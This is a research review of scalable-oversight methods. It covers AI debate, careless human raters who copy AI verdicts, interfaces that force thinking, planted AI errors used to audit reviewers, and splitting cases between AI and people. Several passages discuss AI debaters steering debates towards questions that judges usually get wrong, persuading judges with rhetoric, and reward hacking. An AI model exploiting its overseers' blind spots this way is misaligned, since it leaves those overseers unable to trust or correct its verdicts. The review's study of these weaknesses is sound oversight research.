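Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models with either a standard AI judge or a deliberately weakened one. The weakened judge's verdicts were much less reliable, but when the first debater could reply to its critic, the model trained with that judge became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply. An extra turn can thus make up for some lack of ability, but it would do less for a careless person who doesn't read it.

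Careful reading doesn't fully protect people either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. Participants had to mark every turn as read, and the researchers excluded anyone who read too fast or failed a question about the story. The changes still moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

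Pooling judgments makes a shift of that size larger. If judges are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time. If rhetoric on the wrong side lowers each judge's accuracy to 51.4%, the majority is right only 53% of the time.

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as some amateurs are unusually good at forecasting world events. They suggest several ways to identify them, including comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people given more time. Comparing judges with each other could favour people who copy the same AI, for the same reason that the Dawid–Skene method goes wrong. Comparison with people given more time is better suited to finding careless judges.

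### Tolerating errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving (2025) try to make debate safe while assuming only that human judges answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

In their proposal, one AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate depends on people's answers to smaller questions. Bob may replace some of those answers with any he likes, as long as his rule for choosing which to replace covers no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many errors wherever they fell. To keep Bob within his limit, the developers could save a copy of him at the start and ask it which answers it would replace in a random sample of questions.

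This proposal works well when carelessness is scattered. If different judges make mistakes on different questions, asking several of them removes most of the errors. Errors that judges copy from the same AI are harder to remove, because asking more people who copy it doesn't help.

It also makes a low ε misleading. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the majority of the team with two careful raters is wrong on about 9% of ordinary questions, compared with 16% for the unaided team. But the AI is wrong on nearly all of that 9%, and debaters might learn to steer towards such questions. If the AI were wrong on half the questions that came up in trained debates, the team would be wrong on 44% of them. Hilton and Irving recognise the general problem that a debate may concentrate on strange questions that people mostly get wrong, even if people are usually right about ordinary ones.

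In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Dai also worries that even a small ε may let Bob defeat a true claim. In a debate about whether one program will ever stop running, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could replace every useful answer and stay within his limit. A reply suggests giving larger or more expert teams more time to answer some of the questions more accurately. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though this sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

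Spending more time on a sample of questions would be especially useful for measuring carelessness. Developers could take some of the questions that come up in trained debates, give them to people with ample time and no AI verdict, and count how often the usual judges had answered differently. This would reveal many errors that come from copying or skimming, but not the errors that careful people also make.

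## Ways to raise the care of the least careful reviewer

Asking reviewers to think harder has had mixed results, partly because a careless person can click through a prompt as easily as through an AI's verdict. Planting known AI errors is a better way to find careless reviewers. Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure about raises overall accuracy, but it hardly narrowed the gap between diligent and careless reviewers in an experiment that sorted people by effort.

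### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and reason before they can continue. Medicine and aviation have long used such features, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Software that gives AI advice might delay its suggestion so that people form their own view first and then compare the two.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of such interfaces on a nutrition task. Looking at pictures of meals, 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and choose the best substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested both and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

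When the AI was wrong, 27% of people with a thinking-first interface picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of people who only saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. People without AI did better than either group, at 49%. Across all cases, the thinking-first interfaces made no clear difference to accuracy compared with the ordinary display.

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by need for cognition.

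| Correct when the AI was wrong | Ordinary display | Thinking-first interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Ingredient and substitute, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Ingredient and substitute, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

They concluded that the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy thinking, and warned that such interfaces could widen existing gaps. The figures only partly support that conclusion. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, which is the step that reveals the AI's mistake. The gains were unequal only for the full answer, which also required people to weigh flavour against carbohydrate, so the difference may reflect skill. It could also be chance, because each of the four percentages for the full answer has a standard error of about 2 points.

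With the ordinary display, people with high need for cognition chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with low need for cognition. The low group made more mistakes of their own, perhaps because some barely read the suggestion. Of the 260 people recruited, the researchers removed 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results exclude the most careless people.

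People who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the thinking-first interfaces less than the ordinary display, while people who don't enjoy thinking showed no such dislike. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter interfaces for them. A company could try this on careless raters without annoying the careful ones, but it would first have to find out who is careless.

### Questions about the AI's plan

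Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared several forcing functions in AI-assisted writing. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

One group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step. A second had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone had already read the plan and draft and given a first opinion, so the experiment tested whether questions make people reconsider, not whether thinking first helps.

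People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. That was the only clear difference in overreliance. Neither group differed clearly from the control group, which got no prompt, so the claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" rests only on a comparison with the what-if question. People found the two questions together most helpful, but answering both didn't clearly reduce overreliance either.

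The prompts showed no sign of working better for some kinds of people than others, including those with high need for cognition. This evidence is weak because each group had only 45 to 60 people. The statistical model behind this finding also ranks both the prompts and the tasks in roughly the opposite order to the raw results, which suggests a coding error. Such an error would reverse the direction of the effects but wouldn't create or hide differences between kinds of people.

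Interviews with 12 other participants suggest how questions might get a careless reviewer to read more. Some had skipped the plan until a question forced them to open it, and many then went back to the source material too. But the questions had no right or wrong answers, so a reviewer who wanted to finish quickly could choose any option and move on.

### Advice on how to use the AI

Careless users might also do better if someone told them how to use the AI well. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two randomised trials among econometrics students at a Chilean university, who all had access to a chatbot built from course materials. Before the midterm exam, a third of the students received three emails encouraging them to try the chatbot. The emails raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but had no detectable effect on grades.

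Before the final exam, about half the students received three emails with advice and prompts to copy. One prompt told the chatbot to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and guide the student one step at a time. Another asked it to solve an exercise and then identify which part of its solution might be wrong.

This guidance raised exam performance by 0.21 standard deviations and the pass rate by about 13 percentage points, from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from the open questions, not the multiple-choice ones. Guidance also raised use of the chatbot by 11 points, but encouragement had done the same without improving grades, so extra use alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The emailed prompts may also have helped by naming topics such as probit models, which indicated what to revise.

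Gallegos reports no results by type of student. The pass rate is weak evidence that students near the pass mark gained more than average, because it rose by more than the 8 or so points expected if everyone's grade had risen by the same amount. But the difference could easily be chance, and weak students aren't necessarily careless.

The advice reached nearly all the students who were due to get the emails. Only 8% said they had neither received them nor heard the advice from someone else. Far fewer seem to have acted on it. The share who said they used the chatbot fully as a tutor rose by 12 percentage points, from 34%. Overseers could get similar advice, such as to ask the assistant for the best evidence against its verdict, but a careless overseer could read it and ignore it.

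Building the guidance into the tool may work better. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, assigned 2,440 Belgian secondary students to learn about income tax with ordinary materials, a generic chatbot, or a chatbot that was tailored to the curriculum and adapted to each student's answers. They estimate that the tailored chatbot raised the share who finished by 9.7 percentage points. The additional finishers would otherwise have given up, so the chatbot must have helped some of the less persistent students.

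The study's finding that the generic chatbot lowered completion by 5 points is doubtful, because in its raw figures 23.8% finished with the chatbot and 19.3% with ordinary materials.

### Planting the AI's mistakes

Airport security uses a more direct method, called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives managers a catch rate for each screener and gives screeners something to find on days when no passenger carries a weapon. The equivalent in AI oversight is a gold item on which the assistant is set to show a wrong verdict.

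A manager can't easily identify careless raters with ordinary gold items if the AI usually gets those items right. If the assistant is right on 90% of gold items, a rater who copies its every verdict scores 90%, and the careful rater from the earlier two-rater example scores 91.4%. The manager would need to test each of them on more than 3,000 gold items to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck.

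If the assistant is wrong on every gold item, the copier scores zero and the careful rater scores 54%. Ten items are then enough to tell them apart, because the careful rater has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing all ten. More items are needed to identify the careless rater in the example, who catches 18% of the errors. With 20 items and a pass mark of seven, the careful rater would fail about 3% of the time and the careless rater would pass about 5% of the time.

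The planted errors have to suit what the manager wants to measure. Obvious errors, such as the simple slips in the earlier emissions tables, mostly test whether someone looked, while difficult ones also test skill. But a rater who secretly pastes each case into another chatbot may catch the obvious errors without reading anything.

Planted errors can also make people check more, but on their own they may work best on the reviewers who need the least prompting. In the earlier model, one reviewer starts checking when the AI's error rate passes 5%, and the other when it passes 20%. Neither checks an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. If the company plants enough errors to raise the rate to 6%, the first reviewer starts checking and the second still doesn't, which opens a gap between them.

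At that error rate, checking would be worthwhile for the reluctant reviewer only if each caught error were worth about $3.33 to them instead of $1. The company could make up the difference with a bonus for catching planted errors. Because it already knows the answers, it can also tell reviewers their results immediately. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people rejected more wrong advice when they received both pay and feedback. The drawbacks are that reviewers spend time on invented mistakes and may start to reject more of the AI's correct verdicts.

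### How much a careless rater's vote is worth

Once a company knows how often each rater catches planted errors, it can drop the worst raters or give their votes less weight. But a careless rater's objection may deserve as much weight as a careful one's. In the two-rater example, the careful rater objects to 54% of wrong verdicts and 4.5% of right ones, and the careless rater to 18% and 1.5%. Both are therefore 12 times as likely to object to a wrong verdict as to a right one. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, an objection from either rater means the verdict has a 57% chance of being wrong.

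A careful rater's approval lowers the chance that a verdict is wrong from 10% to about 5%, while a careless rater's lowers it only to 8.5%. The company should therefore discount a careless rater's approvals but still look into their objections, which fits well with a rule that sends a case for review after any objection. This works only if raters who don't check copy the AI, because if they click at random, their objections mean little too.

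### Choosing which cases people see

A company can also change which cases people judge. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose between AI, people and both without testing every arrangement. They use a single curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI working alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). A person should therefore get the case only if

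V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

When the AI's confidence is 50%, it can do no better than guess, while people are right about 62% of the time. When its confidence is 81%, it is right 81% of the time alone, but people who see that figure are right only 79% of the time.

The economists call V a "sufficient statistic" because a designer who knows it, and how often the AI gives each probability, needs no theory of how people think or how hard they try. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the software words it or which other cases the AI handles. The shape of the curve also shows whether to give people the exact probability. If the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a U, average accuracy at two probabilities is at least as high as accuracy at their midpoint, so replacing both with the midpoint can't raise average accuracy.

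Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve by having 1,501 people fact-check statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probabilities, received feedback and were paid for accuracy. The curve was roughly convex, and people did better than the AI only when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. The researchers then tested the resulting designs on 2,000 new people.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
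|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is sure, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |
| AI when it is sure, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |

The curve predicted the results of every design to within 1.6 points. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful ones added almost nothing.

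Dividing the work this way also removes the cases where people are least careful. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. They also gave their own opinions too much weight, especially when they hadn't looked anything up. This was the main reason they did worse than the AI when it was confident.

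Agarwal and colleagues also sorted people by effort, which is unusual in this field. They recorded how often each person said they had looked something up in the first half of the task, then measured accuracy in the second half. They sorted people by skill as well, and used each group's curve to predict the gap under different designs.

| How researchers sorted people | Gap if people decide everything with AI help | Gap if AI decides when it is sure |
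|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Understanding the instructions | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Accuracy in the first half | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |

When the AI decides the cases it is sure about, the two gaps that mostly reflect skill shrink by 40–50%, but the gap in effort hardly changes. People still judge a little under half of the statements, and on those the gap between the high-effort and low-effort groups works out at more than 4 points. Choosing separately which cases the AI decides for the low-effort group would raise that group's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

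These figures are predictions, and they don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They also don't cover a design in which people work entirely without AI, so they can't show whether AI help widened the effort gap.

If people decide everything with AI help, keeping only the half who looked things up most would raise average accuracy by about 1 point, less than the gain from letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident. Selecting people by effort matters much more when a majority has to overrule the AI, as in the earlier example of five raters.

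### Replacing careless raters with AI

A rater who copies the AI adds cost and a false sense of security, so a company might as well use the AI alone. The August 2026 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper strengthens this case. With web access, the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly alone. According to the curve, people who saw its probabilities and made every decision would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy to 86.7%, just 0.3 percentage points above the AI alone.

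The AI may be even more accurate than its score suggests. The researchers examined 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, the model's real error rate is nearer 5% than the measured 14%. A company that used such statements as gold items would mark careful raters down for correct answers.

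The predictions for people are less certain because they depend on people responding to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. People who work with a very accurate AI for months may check less than participants did in an hour-long session, which would strengthen the case for replacing them.

Replacing careless raters with AI would also free up money for careful ones. Suppose a company pays 50 cents for each of 100,000 quick ratings. For the same $50,000, it could have the AI do the rating and pay experts $25 a case to check 2,000 of the AI's ratings thoroughly.

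The main reply is that someone must still check the AI. Agarwal and colleagues could decide when to trust GPT-5.6 Sol only because they had thousands of statements people had already labelled. A developer needs new labels whenever the model or the task changes, and may have none for the hardest questions in scalable oversight. An AI rater may also make the same mistakes as the AI it rates, especially if both come from the same developer. If the AI decides whenever it is sure, nobody sees its confident mistakes. In some settings, as the economists note, society may prefer people to make the final decision even if they are less accurate.

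A careful audit solves part of this problem. If the AI is wrong on 5% of the 100,000 cases, the experts' random sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1 percentage point. Rare errors are much harder to find. If one verdict in 10,000 approves something dangerous, the sample has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Even careful people become less alert when they almost never see what they are looking for, so the company would need to plant errors in the experts' work too.
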